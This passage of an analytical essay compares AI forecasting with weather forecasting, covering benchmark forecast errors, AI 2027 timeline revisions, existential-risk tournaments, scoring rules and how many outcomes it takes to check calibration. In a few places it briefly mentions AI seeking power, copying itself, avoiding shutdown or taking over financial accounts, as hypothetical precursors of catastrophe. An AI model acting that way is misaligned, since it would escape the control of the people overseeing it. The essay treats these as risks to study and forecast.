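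The panel as a whole also made later benchmark forecasts that were too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey from November and December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

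A reader pointed out that this 33% meant solving 5 of 15 problems. With so few problems, chance alone can easily move a system's score by 12 percentage points. The panel's question counted the best score reached on any set, so a lucky result raised the outcome permanently. Part of the apparent progress may therefore have been noise, though forecasters should have allowed for this. Todd puts the score at 53% by the end of 2025, far above the 23% he had forecast for the end of 2026.

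By spring 2026 the panel had seen several such surprises. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts that spring for the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that it completes 80% of the time. The best figure when the survey opened in April was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos.

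The experts had expected a little more than one doubling in eight months, and almost all of that growth had happened within three weeks of the survey's opening. Todd predicted 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, and in October he thought that forecast was on track.

The panel's typical benchmark forecast was too low in all three surveys, so there is no clear sign that it has learned to correct this error. But the questions differed each time, and three surveys are too few to establish a trend. The panel had also received little scored feedback. After the survey of late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute did not yet know which of its forecasters were the most accurate.

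There is better evidence that people changed their minds. In both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, who had underestimated AI more than the experts in the earlier tournament, moved about twice as far. They now expect an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, while the experts expect it by 2030. Nobody can score the impact ratings until 2040, so it isn't yet known whether the revised ratings are more accurate.

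Superforecasters were also the most optimistic group about AI's ability to do their own work. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, by 2028. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably drawn level with skilled human forecasters. The forecasts were about AI beating the superforecasters, so the question remains open, but all three dates look late.

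Forecasts about mathematics were further off. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem of the kind on the Millennium Prize list was about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance of this happening by December 2027. The median expert on the *Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help to, by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The survey's median and Todd's 7% look far too pessimistic, but an early solution would not count against the panel's 60%.

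The forecasters were more accurate about the economy. Most expected AI to have had no large effect on output or employment by now, and they were right. They predicted that AI would assist with about 4% of work tasks at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters underestimated revenue, however. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

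### "AI 2027" and other graded predictions

The AI Futures Project's scenario "AI 2027", published in 2025, describes month by month how AI might take over AI research and then improve very rapidly. Todd considers it among the most accurate forecasts of the period, though critics thought it wildly fast. In the scenario, the largest AI company has annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026; Anthropic's actual figure was around $65 billion. According to the project's own August assessment, which Todd cites, events overall had moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

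The scenario was therefore somewhat too fast in general and much too slow on revenue. Its dates followed the course of events its authors thought most likely, and their median dates were later. A story with one date for each event can be accurate, but nobody can check its calibration because it gives no ranges. The authors also graded the overall pace themselves, which is awkward.

Todd finds that AI company leaders were the only group whose predictions were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. His rule of thumb is that things they predicted would happen within six months took six to 18 months. They rarely gave probabilities.

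The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that publishes ten predictions for the following year, graded its 2025 predictions as two hits, five partial successes and three misses. Because half the predictions were partial successes, the total depends mostly on how generous the grader is. In 1889, H. H. Clayton wanted written rules for scoring vague weather forecasts for the same reason.

### Revisions to the dates

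Many forecasters also predict when AI will match or surpass people at most work. None of these predictions has come true yet, so scoring them is difficult. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the field lacks resolved forecasts with which to check calibration. But forecasters' revisions to their dates give some indirect evidence.

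A forecaster with sound probabilities should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that AI will reach some milestone by 2030, and expects next year's news to move that figure to either 30% or 10%. The two moves must be equally likely, or they would not average 20% and the forecaster should already have given a different figure. Median dates, however, should normally move later as years pass without the event. If the chance were the same every year, the median would move a full year later for each year of waiting. A long run of moves to earlier dates therefore suggests that the original forecasts were too late.

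Sarma and colleagues report that between two surveys of AI researchers a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The median for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. They take the agreement among different methods as a sign that the shift is real. The shift is also a reason to doubt the older forecasts, and possibly the current ones. But changes between surveys may partly reflect who answered, and the wording of the question alone can move the median by 10 to 15 years.

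The AI Futures Project has publicly revised its forecasts several times in 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They had added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, and they felt "somewhat more confident".

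Less than three months later they made a much larger change. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. All of them now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow its development. Kokotajlo, whose forecast had been the earliest, had previously given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

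They responded promptly and openly to evidence against their own model, and tried to work out why the model had failed, though they reached no firm conclusion. But the evidence was an uncertain estimate. METR would not have been surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and at the lower end the August model would have looked much less wrong.

The new dates also depend on the method. Simple extrapolations put the arrival of such AI between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. The project's full model, restricted to runs that matched the new estimate, gave a median of February 2027. It is too early to tell whether the forecasters have corrected their error or overreacted, as the AI Digest respondents did to a small extent after o3.

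These revisions have gone in both directions. The scenario put the takeover of AI research in 2027, its authors later leaned towards the end of the decade, and the title of the November update puts it in 2027 "after all". This is less suspicious than a steady drift in one direction, but moving back and forth by a year or more within months suggests that any single date should come with a wide range.

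If the project is right about 2027, its members will learn the outcome soon, but it may be hard to score. Outsiders cannot observe whether a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI. Other forecasters have tried to avoid this problem by letting people decide the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel when most panellists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, and the experts' median answer is 2050. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that it exists.

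## Forecasts of AI catastrophe, which have no outcomes to score

The tournament in which superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of an Olympiad gold medal by July 2025 also included questions about disasters that AI might cause by 2100. Unlike forecasts of tomorrow's rain, these forecasts have no comparable past events to draw on and may not be resolved for most of a century. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to score them. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the subject as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

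### The tournament's estimates

The organisers counted a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For catastrophe, the death of at least a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters' median was 2.13% and the experts' was several times as high.

The experts also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter putting the chance of extinction at 12% or more and another quarter at 0.25% or less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that AI divided experts and superforecasters more than any other threat. People who worried more about AI also tended to worry more about nuclear weapons and dangerous diseases, so part of the disagreement may come from a general attitude to danger.

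The medians also depend on who took part and how the organisers worded the question. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement with a long-standing concern about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out before the end. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. One of the institute's staff thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect, which is plausible but untested.

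Other estimates from those years vary just as widely. The philosopher Toby Ord had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10% over roughly the next century. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed experts who were already very concerned about AI and gave an average estimate of 17%. The institute also ran a follow-up debate between 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters.

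| Date | Who | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Toby Ord | Existential catastrophe from AI, 2021–2120 | 10% |
| June–October 2022 | Superforecasters (median) | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| June–October 2022 | AI experts (median) | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| May 2022–October 2023 | Concerned experts (average) | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 17% |
| April–May 2023 | Concerned group after debate (median) | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
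| April–May 2023 | Sceptical group after debate (median) | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |

The events are not identical, but the differences in definition are far too small to explain a range from 0.12% to 20%.

### How little the debate changed

The tournament's organisers paid participants for persuading others as well as for accuracy. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views.

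One possible reason is that the discussions were poor. Some participants later complained about hurried notes, anonymous teammates and waits of a week or more for a reply. The follow-up debate was a better test. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31, some of it on video calls. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the debate was not what had changed their minds.

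The two groups' forecasts were closer on other questions. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

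Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence confirming their views when there is little risk that an outcome will embarrass them. As evidence, they cite their finding that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. This pattern fits their suspicion, but people who honestly believed that the danger was decades away would also forecast this way.

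Near-term accuracy has not shown which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' scores on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risk and found that all the correlations were close to zero. Thirty-eight questions give only a rough measure of one person's skill, so the comparison could have missed a moderate correlation. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030.

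### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government needs a reason it can explain before it imposes burdens on people, for example by restricting the release of AI models. They identify three ways a forecaster could supply such a reason, and think all three fail.

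The first is to count past cases, as an insurer does when it estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. But no class of past events resembles extinction by AI. Forecasters have tried comparing it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but these provide little evidence about whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

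Without past outcomes to score, a forecaster can calculate the risk from a trusted theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how governments behave, and nobody has a tested model of either.

The remaining way to judge these forecasts is by the forecaster's record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to extinction, and that ordinary scores barely penalise a person who exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, but the second never gives a probability below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, with probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts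 to tell reliably from their Brier scores that the first is better.

The figure of a trillion overstates the problem. Nearly all the noise comes from ordinary events, and from the two forecasters having different ones. If both forecast the same events, about 80,000 would be enough, including about 800 with a true probability below 1%. The second forecaster would expect 8 of those 800 to happen, but only about 4 would. Weather forecasters routinely make that many low-probability forecasts, so they can find out whether events they give a 2% chance happen less often than that. Forecasters of AI catastrophe don't have 800 comparable events, so they can't check their forecasts this way.

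Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to study its risks or take up forecasting. They mention possible biases in the other direction but set them aside because they think people who want to restrict AI have the burden of proof. That is a political position, and it doesn't make a low estimate better supported than a high one.

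Surveys of AI researchers have a selection problem too. In 2023, AI Impacts, which runs the best-known series, expanded its invitations from authors at two publication venues to authors at six. This makes the sample more varied, but worried researchers may still be more likely to answer.

### Replies

A government that does nothing about AI risk is also acting on a judgment about how large the risk is. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that the uncertainty affects arguments against restricting AI development as well as arguments for it. The essay calls such restrictions unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, which is hard to know if nobody can estimate the risk.

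A decision may not need a precise estimate, however. A doctoral researcher whom the AI critic Gary Marcus quoted in his newsletter argues that such probabilities matter only in relation to particular decisions, so the first step is to find the threshold at which the decision would change. Suppose a policy would halve the chance of extinction. It is worth adopting if

probability of extinction × ½ × harm of extinction > cost of the policy

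If the policy costs a thousandth as much as the harm, the threshold is 0.2%. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the experts' 3% are both above it, so the policy is worth adopting on either forecast. One sceptic in the follow-up debate similarly wrote that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity should lead to the same response as a 25% chance. If the policy costs a hundredth as much as the harm, the threshold is 2%, and the policy is worth adopting on the experts' forecast but not on the superforecasters'.

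This calculation doesn't work for people who consider extinction almost infinitely bad, because any probability above zero would justify any sacrifice to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare that reasoning to Pascal's wager. They prefer policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for the arrival of human-level AI more like military planners, who prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

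A second reply is that people can judge an argument on its merits even if its author has no record. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the danger into steps:

- a 65% chance that it becomes feasible to build AI systems that plan and act strategically
- an 80% chance of strong incentives to build and use them
- a 40% chance that safe versions are much harder to build than tempting but unsafe ones
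- a 65% chance that some of the unsafe ones seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage

Multiplying these probabilities gives 13.5%, not counting the further steps that lead to an existential catastrophe. Listing the probabilities separately lets a critic say which one is wrong and why. But small disagreements compound, so raising every probability by ten percentage points gives 25%, and lowering every one by ten gives 6%. Tornado forecasters also multiply the probabilities of separate steps, but they can check the early steps against the weather.

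Some evidence relevant to these forecasts arrives within a few years, but whether it helps depends on how firmly researchers can connect it to a catastrophe.

### Forecasting the precursors

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept forecasts of AI milestones, because a forecaster can build a record on them. A forecaster can also build a record on smaller events that might precede a catastrophe. McCaslin and colleagues turned their experts' suggestions into 75 questions with detailed rules for deciding the answers. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems will do something on the scale of freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for more than a year. Another is whether developers will have to disable an AI, at a cost of over $5 million, because it has tried to gain power, for example by taking over financial accounts or copying itself.

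A third question is, in effect, about how AI will do on safety tests. It resolves "yes" if by 2070 no AI combines very general abilities with good results on the best available tests of whether it behaves as intended. The AI Digest's questions about how dangerous OpenAI would rate its own models are similar, and have already resolved.

With enough questions of this kind, researchers could measure a forecaster's calibration and resolution on incidents, dangerous capabilities and test results. This would be useful, because someone who keeps predicting incidents that don't occur probably misunderstands something about present AI systems. But the results would not measure the chance that an incident leads to catastrophe. Tornado forecasters similarly need to know how often rotating storms produce tornadoes, but they can estimate this from decades of tornado records.

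The two sides may also expect the same precursors. In the tournament, the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed in their forecasts of 45 shorter-term indicators. If both sides make the same forecasts for the next five years, scoring those forecasts can't show which side is right about 2100.

### Conditional questions

A conditional question tries to fill the gap by asking people in advance how a precursor would change their minds. If *C* is the precursor and *X* the catastrophe, a consistent forecaster's answers must satisfy

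P(*X*) = P(*C*) × P(*X* if *C*) + P(not *C*) × P(*X* if not *C*)

The Forecasting Research Institute illustrates this with a concerned participant who starts at 25%. The participant gives some reassuring development a 20% chance, and would move to 6.2% if it happened and 29.7% if it didn't:

20% × 6.2% + 80% × 29.7% = 25%

Learning the answer to the question would add 0.2 × (0.25 − 0.062)² + 0.8 × (0.297 − 0.25)² = 0.009 to the resolution part of the Brier score. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would add 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.19, about 20 times as much. The institute reports that at least half of the people in each group had a question that was worth, by the institute's own measure, 5% to 10% as much as knowing for certain.

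One of the best questions for the two groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, the answer should narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, leaving most of their disagreement unresolved.

McCaslin and colleagues found much the same with eight superforecasters. Their most informative question, about AI causing large-scale deaths with an ineffective response, was 6.3% as informative as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The best of the popular questions they took from forecasting sites was 0.3% as informative. The evidence for all these figures is thin, because they come from eight people answering difficult questions quickly. The top question also describes something close to the catastrophe itself, and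 by then a warning would be of limited use.

Once the precursor in a conditional forecast has resolved, researchers can score the probability the forecaster gave it and check whether the forecaster then changed their estimate of catastrophe as promised. Nobody can check whether 6.2% was the correct new estimate, so a forecaster could pass both checks and still be wrong about the probability of catastrophe by a factor of a hundred.

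Forecasts conditional on a policy are also easy to misread as estimates of its effect. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, give the example of mask mandates, which governments are more likely to impose when many people are dying. The same could happen with a ban on some kind of AI. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI is dangerous, and that if it is, a ban would cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10%. Governments pass the ban 60% of the time if the AI is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is harmless. The chance of catastrophe is then 6% given a ban and 2% given no ban, even though the ban reduces the danger. Karger, Monrad and colleagues avoid this problem by asking forecasters to imagine that a government adopts the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged.

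### Agreement with other skilled forecasters

Participants could not wait until 2100 to be rewarded, so the tournament used reciprocal scoring for the long-term questions. This method rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. The idea is that if the others are skilled and trying hard, the best way to predict their answer is to work out the right one.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested this in June 2021 with 1,284 people and ten questions on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices, all due to resolve within four weeks. They randomly assigned people to compete on Brier scores, to compete on closeness to a panel of superforecasters, or to receive no score. The two scored groups' best guesses were about equally accurate, and more accurate than the unscored group's. On full ranges, the group scored against superforecasters did slightly worse than the Brier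 group.

This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder. But the superforecasters in the experiment were competing for the best Brier score, so the outcomes still indirectly influenced everyone's answers. With extinction, everyone is predicting the forecasts of people who will never be scored against an outcome either.

The theory also assumes that each forecaster's information is right on average. Suppose instead that everyone has read the same misleading material, so that their information centres on the true value *θ* plus a shared error *b*. Each forecaster then does best to answer *θ* + *b*, and the expected gap between one forecaster and the rest is

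(*θ* + *b*) − (*θ* + *b*) = 0

The shared error cancels out, however large it is. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the tournament's published medians are obvious numbers for later participants to copy, which could bring estimates closer together without new evidence.

In the tournament, the people who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of every risk. That would favour the superforecasters if these reciprocal scores indicate accuracy about the distant future, which nobody has been able to test. The superforecasters were better than the experts at predicting other superforecasters, but no better at predicting the experts. They belong to a fairly small community and often discuss forecasts with one another, so their advantage may have come from already knowing what their colleagues thought.

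### Warnings that change the outcome

A forecast of rain doesn't affect the rain. Even a tornado warning that saves lives doesn't change the tornado, so the Weather Service can still check whether one occurred. But a warning about AI is partly meant to make people act, and their actions can change whether the disaster happens.

Suppose the risk would be 20% if nobody published a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast reduces it by half a point. A forecaster who announces 20% lowers the risk to 10%, so the forecast is twice the actual risk. Only a forecast of 13.3% would still be correct after publication. If the forecaster issued many warnings like the first, the record would show overforecasting, and someone trying to improve the score would learn to announce lower risks.

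The follow-up debate shows signs of this. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Their estimates already included a guess about how people would respond to warnings like their own.

Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Sarma and colleagues note that predictions of rapid progress attract money and talent, which may speed up that progress. Gordon Moore said something similar about his own law of computer chips, which companies treated as a schedule to keep up with.

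Forecasters of other hazards can often avoid the problem by estimating the risk if nobody intervenes. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that this works for asteroids but not for AI. It is unclear what "no intervention" would mean for AI, because without human activity there would be no AI and no risk, and companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of selling them. If there is no catastrophe by 2100, people may still be unable to tell whether the warnings were mistaken or helped prevent one.

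### Nobody left to keep score

*Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on the forecasting site Metaculus, lets the public forecast whether AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. The series closes on 1 July 2100. One version of the follow-up debate's definition of existential catastrophe would take even longer to check, because it requires civilisation to remain collapsed for at least a million years.

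Extinction also removes the incentive a proper scoring rule gives forecasters to report what they believe. The Brier score normally penalises a forecaster who announces 0% for something that then happens. If nobody would survive to apply that penalty, a forecaster who cared only about the score would announce 0% whatever they believed. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, has the same problem. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that its infinite penalty for a wrong 0% encourages high estimates, but nobody could impose it after an extinction. Catastrophes that leave most people alive don't have this problem, which is a reason to ask about them separately.

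If humanity survives to 2100, that will be very weak evidence about who was right. The median forecast of survival was 99.62% among superforecasters and 97% among experts, so survival will favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1.

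## Which conditions AI forecasters share with weather forecasters

Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no outcomes to learn from, while forecasters of AI progress get some every year. The table compares both groups with forecasters of daily rain and of tornadoes. The first six rows cover the forecasting environment, which forecasters mostly have to accept, and the last six cover institutions, which people can change.

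| Feature | Daily rain | Tornadoes | AI progress | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many outcomes | Present: hundreds a year per office | Partial: many nationally, few per office | Partial: perhaps dozens of scored questions a year | Absent: none so far |
| Short delay | Present: hours to days | Present: hours to days | Partial: months to years | Absent: decades |
| Clear definition | Present: 0.01 inch in a gauge | Partial: clear, but some go unreported | Partial: clear for test scores, disputed for "human-level" AI | Partial: deaths are countable, but people may dispute the cause |
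| Independent outcomes | Present: a new weather system every few days | Partial: one outbreak brings many | Partial: most depend on one trend | Absent: a single event |
| Stable process | Present: constant physics, slowly changing climate | Present: constant physics, slowly changing climate | Absent: methods and tests change within a few years | Absent: depends on systems nobody has built yet |
| Known base rate | Present: long gauge records | Present: decades of reports | Partial: past trends, which can break | Absent: no comparable events |
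| Recorded probabilities | Present: in every forecast | Partial: in outlooks, not in warnings | Partial: in surveys and contests, seldom in public statements | Partial: in a few surveys and tournaments |
| Routine scoring | Present: since the 1960s | Present: for outlooks and warnings | Partial: in separate studies | Absent: nothing to score |
| Baseline to beat | Present: base rate and guidance | Present: local base rate | Partial: trend extrapolation, seldom agreed in advance | Absent: no trend or frequency |
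| Individual feedback | Partial: varies by office | Partial: prompt, but few cases each | Partial: on some platforms | Absent: impossible so far |
| Incentives for accuracy | Partial: proper scores, but also public reactions | Partial: misses cost more than false alarms | Partial: prizes, but also commercial interests | Partial: rewards for predicting other forecasters |
| Tested guidance | Present: scored for decades | Partial: better tested for storm conditions than for tornadoes | Partial: AI systems, tested mainly on other subjects | Absent: no way to test it |

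Counting the marks in each column would be misleading, because some features are useless without others. For example, a proper score doesn't help if the question never resolves. Money and organisation could change most of the lower rows for AI progress from partial to present within a few years, but they could do much less about the upper rows.

### How many outcomes a forecaster needs

Suppose that events to which a forecaster gives 70% really happen 60% of the time. An analyst wants a test that catches this error 80% of the time and wrongly accuses a well-calibrated forecaster only 5% of the time. The number of independent outcomes the analyst needs is

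*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.7 − 0.6)]² ≈ 172

The 1.96 and 0.84 are the numbers of standard deviations on a bell curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. If the error is half as large, so that events forecast at 70% happen 65% of the time, the analyst needs about 680 outcomes.

A weather office that checks two 12-hour periods a day has 172 outcomes after 86 days. Only some of these follow a 70% forecast, so testing the 70% forecasts alone takes longer unless several offices pool their records. But if a forecaster sets every probability ten points too high, the error should be clear within months because every outcome counts as evidence.

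Outcomes arrive much more slowly for AI forecasters than for weather forecasters. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 questions from the 2022 tournament, which is about 13 a year, and only some of them concerned AI. At that rate, 172 outcomes would take more than 13 years. Even if someone had answered 70% to all 38 questions, the test would reliably detect only an error of about 21 points or more.

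Small samples also make it hard to tell which forecaster is better. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) cites a calculation in which a forecaster whose probabilities contain a lot of random noise beats a perfect one in 24% of 50-question tournaments.

For a catastrophe that has never happened, the only evidence of this kind is the number of years without one. If the risk is *r* each year, the chance of *n* uneventful years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. An analyst can reject that level of risk at the 5% level once

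(1 − *r*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Rejecting a 10% yearly risk takes 29 years without the event, and rejecting a 1% risk takes about 298. The AI experts' median estimate of a 3% chance of extinction by 2100 is about 0.04% a year if the risk is spread evenly. Rejecting a risk that small would take about 7,500 years. If extinction doesn't happen before 2100, we will be able to rule out only constant yearly risks above about 4%.

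The risk probably isn't constant, either. Someone who expects it to grow as AI systems become more capable would not be surprised if the 2020s passed without a disaster, and would learn little from that about the 2040s.

### A hundred questions about one trend

One storm can wet dozens of rain gauges, so a day's forecasts for a whole country have fewer independent outcomes than there are gauges. Rain forecasters can get another independent outcome by waiting a few days for a different storm. Many AI questions depend on how fast language models are improving, and that shared cause lasts much longer than a storm.

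Suppose a forecaster answers 100 questions about whether AI systems will reach certain scores next year. Progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, each score has a 90% chance of being reached, and if it is slow, each has a 50% chance. The right probability for every question is therefore 70%. But about 90 or about 50 of the scores will be reached, almost never about 70. After one year, this perfectly calibrated forecaster's probabilities will look either much too low or much too high.

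If ρ is the correlation between any two outcomes, *n* questions provide as much evidence about average calibration as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In this example ρ is 0.04 / 0.21 = 0.19, so the 100 questions are worth about five. Adding more questions hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, which is also about five. At five a year, 172 independent outcomes would take 34 years, even if the speed of progress varied independently from one year to the next.

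The true correlation is uncertain, and it must differ between kinds of question. With a correlation of only 0.05, the 100 questions would count as about 17 independent ones. Todd's mistake about one trend made several of his forecasts too low, but his forecast that AI revenue would reach $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 may prove too high. A set of questions that mixes benchmarks with revenue, adoption and public opinion should therefore have more independent outcomes than the same number of questions about benchmarks alone.

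Rankings can also reward bad forecasting when many questions share a cause. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone in September 2024 forecasting American politics in 2025. The coming presidential election would decide many of the questions. An honest forecaster would average over the two possible winners, but someone who wanted to top the rankings would do better to pick one and answer every question as if that candidate were certain to win.

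The same thing happens in the example of fast and slow progress. These are the expected Brier scores for three people who each give one answer to all 100 questions:

| Answer | If progress is fast | If progress is slow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The calibrated forecaster has the best average score but comes second in either case. A prize for first place can therefore reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe, even though the Brier score is proper. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said he had tried to maximise his chance of winning "rather than maximize the probability of each individual answer being correct".

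Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, because a forecaster who gambles is unlikely to be lucky in all of them. Todd's scorecard covers only one 18-month period, in which progress was fast, so it is weak evidence about which forecasters to trust next time.

### Changing methods, full benchmarks and disputed answers

A forecaster can correct past errors only if the thing being forecast stays much the same. The Weather Service has used the same threshold for precipitation, 0.01 inch, since the 1960s. But according to Sarma and colleagues, scores on leading AI benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release. The best score on FrontierMath is already 94%, so forecasters have little left to predict about it.

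A benchmark that lasts two years provides two yearly outcomes, so 172 outcomes would require 86 such benchmarks. More frequent questions would give more outcomes per benchmark, but consecutive scores on one benchmark are closely related. A forecaster who has learned to add ten points to forecasts for one benchmark also can't be sure the same correction suits its replacement.

Scores can also rise for the wrong reason, when test questions end up in models' training data. Sarma and colleagues suggest keeping some questions secret and writing new ones every month. This would make a benchmark last longer, but its maintainers would have to keep the new questions as hard as the old ones, or forecasters would be predicting how hard the test will be.

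The methods behind AI progress may change too. Some researchers expect present methods to keep improving as developers use more computing power and data, while others think these methods will reach limits that only new designs can overcome. Sarma and colleagues cite estimates that developers will use up the stock of good public text written by people between 2026 and 2032. The corrections forecasters learned before a change in methods could be useless after it. Meteorologists have a milder version of this problem whenever they replace a computer model, but they can run the new model on old weather and refit their equations, whereas nobody can rerun the history of AI with a different method.

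Some questions also get the wrong answer. Paleka and colleagues report that Polymarket, a betting site, has repeatedly resolved questions in mistaken or controversial ways, and that one automated system for resolving questions had an error rate of 1% to 5%. If a share *e* of the answers are wrong, an event with probability *p* will appear to happen with frequency

*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*

If 5% of recorded answers are wrong, events with a true probability of 70% appear to happen 68% of the time, a small error. But events with a true probability of 1% appear to happen 5.9% of the time, so a perfect forecaster would seem to underestimate them about sixfold. Wrong answers therefore distort measured calibration most on questions about unlikely disasters.

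Even a plain test score can change, as when Epoch AI corrected its reported OSWorld outcome for 2025 from 66.3% to 72.6%. Questions about how far AI has automated AI research are harder to answer, because the best evidence is inside AI companies. Sarma and colleagues point out that much of what outsiders know comes from researchers at those companies, who have reason to emphasise AI's contribution.

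### Records and baselines that forecasters could copy

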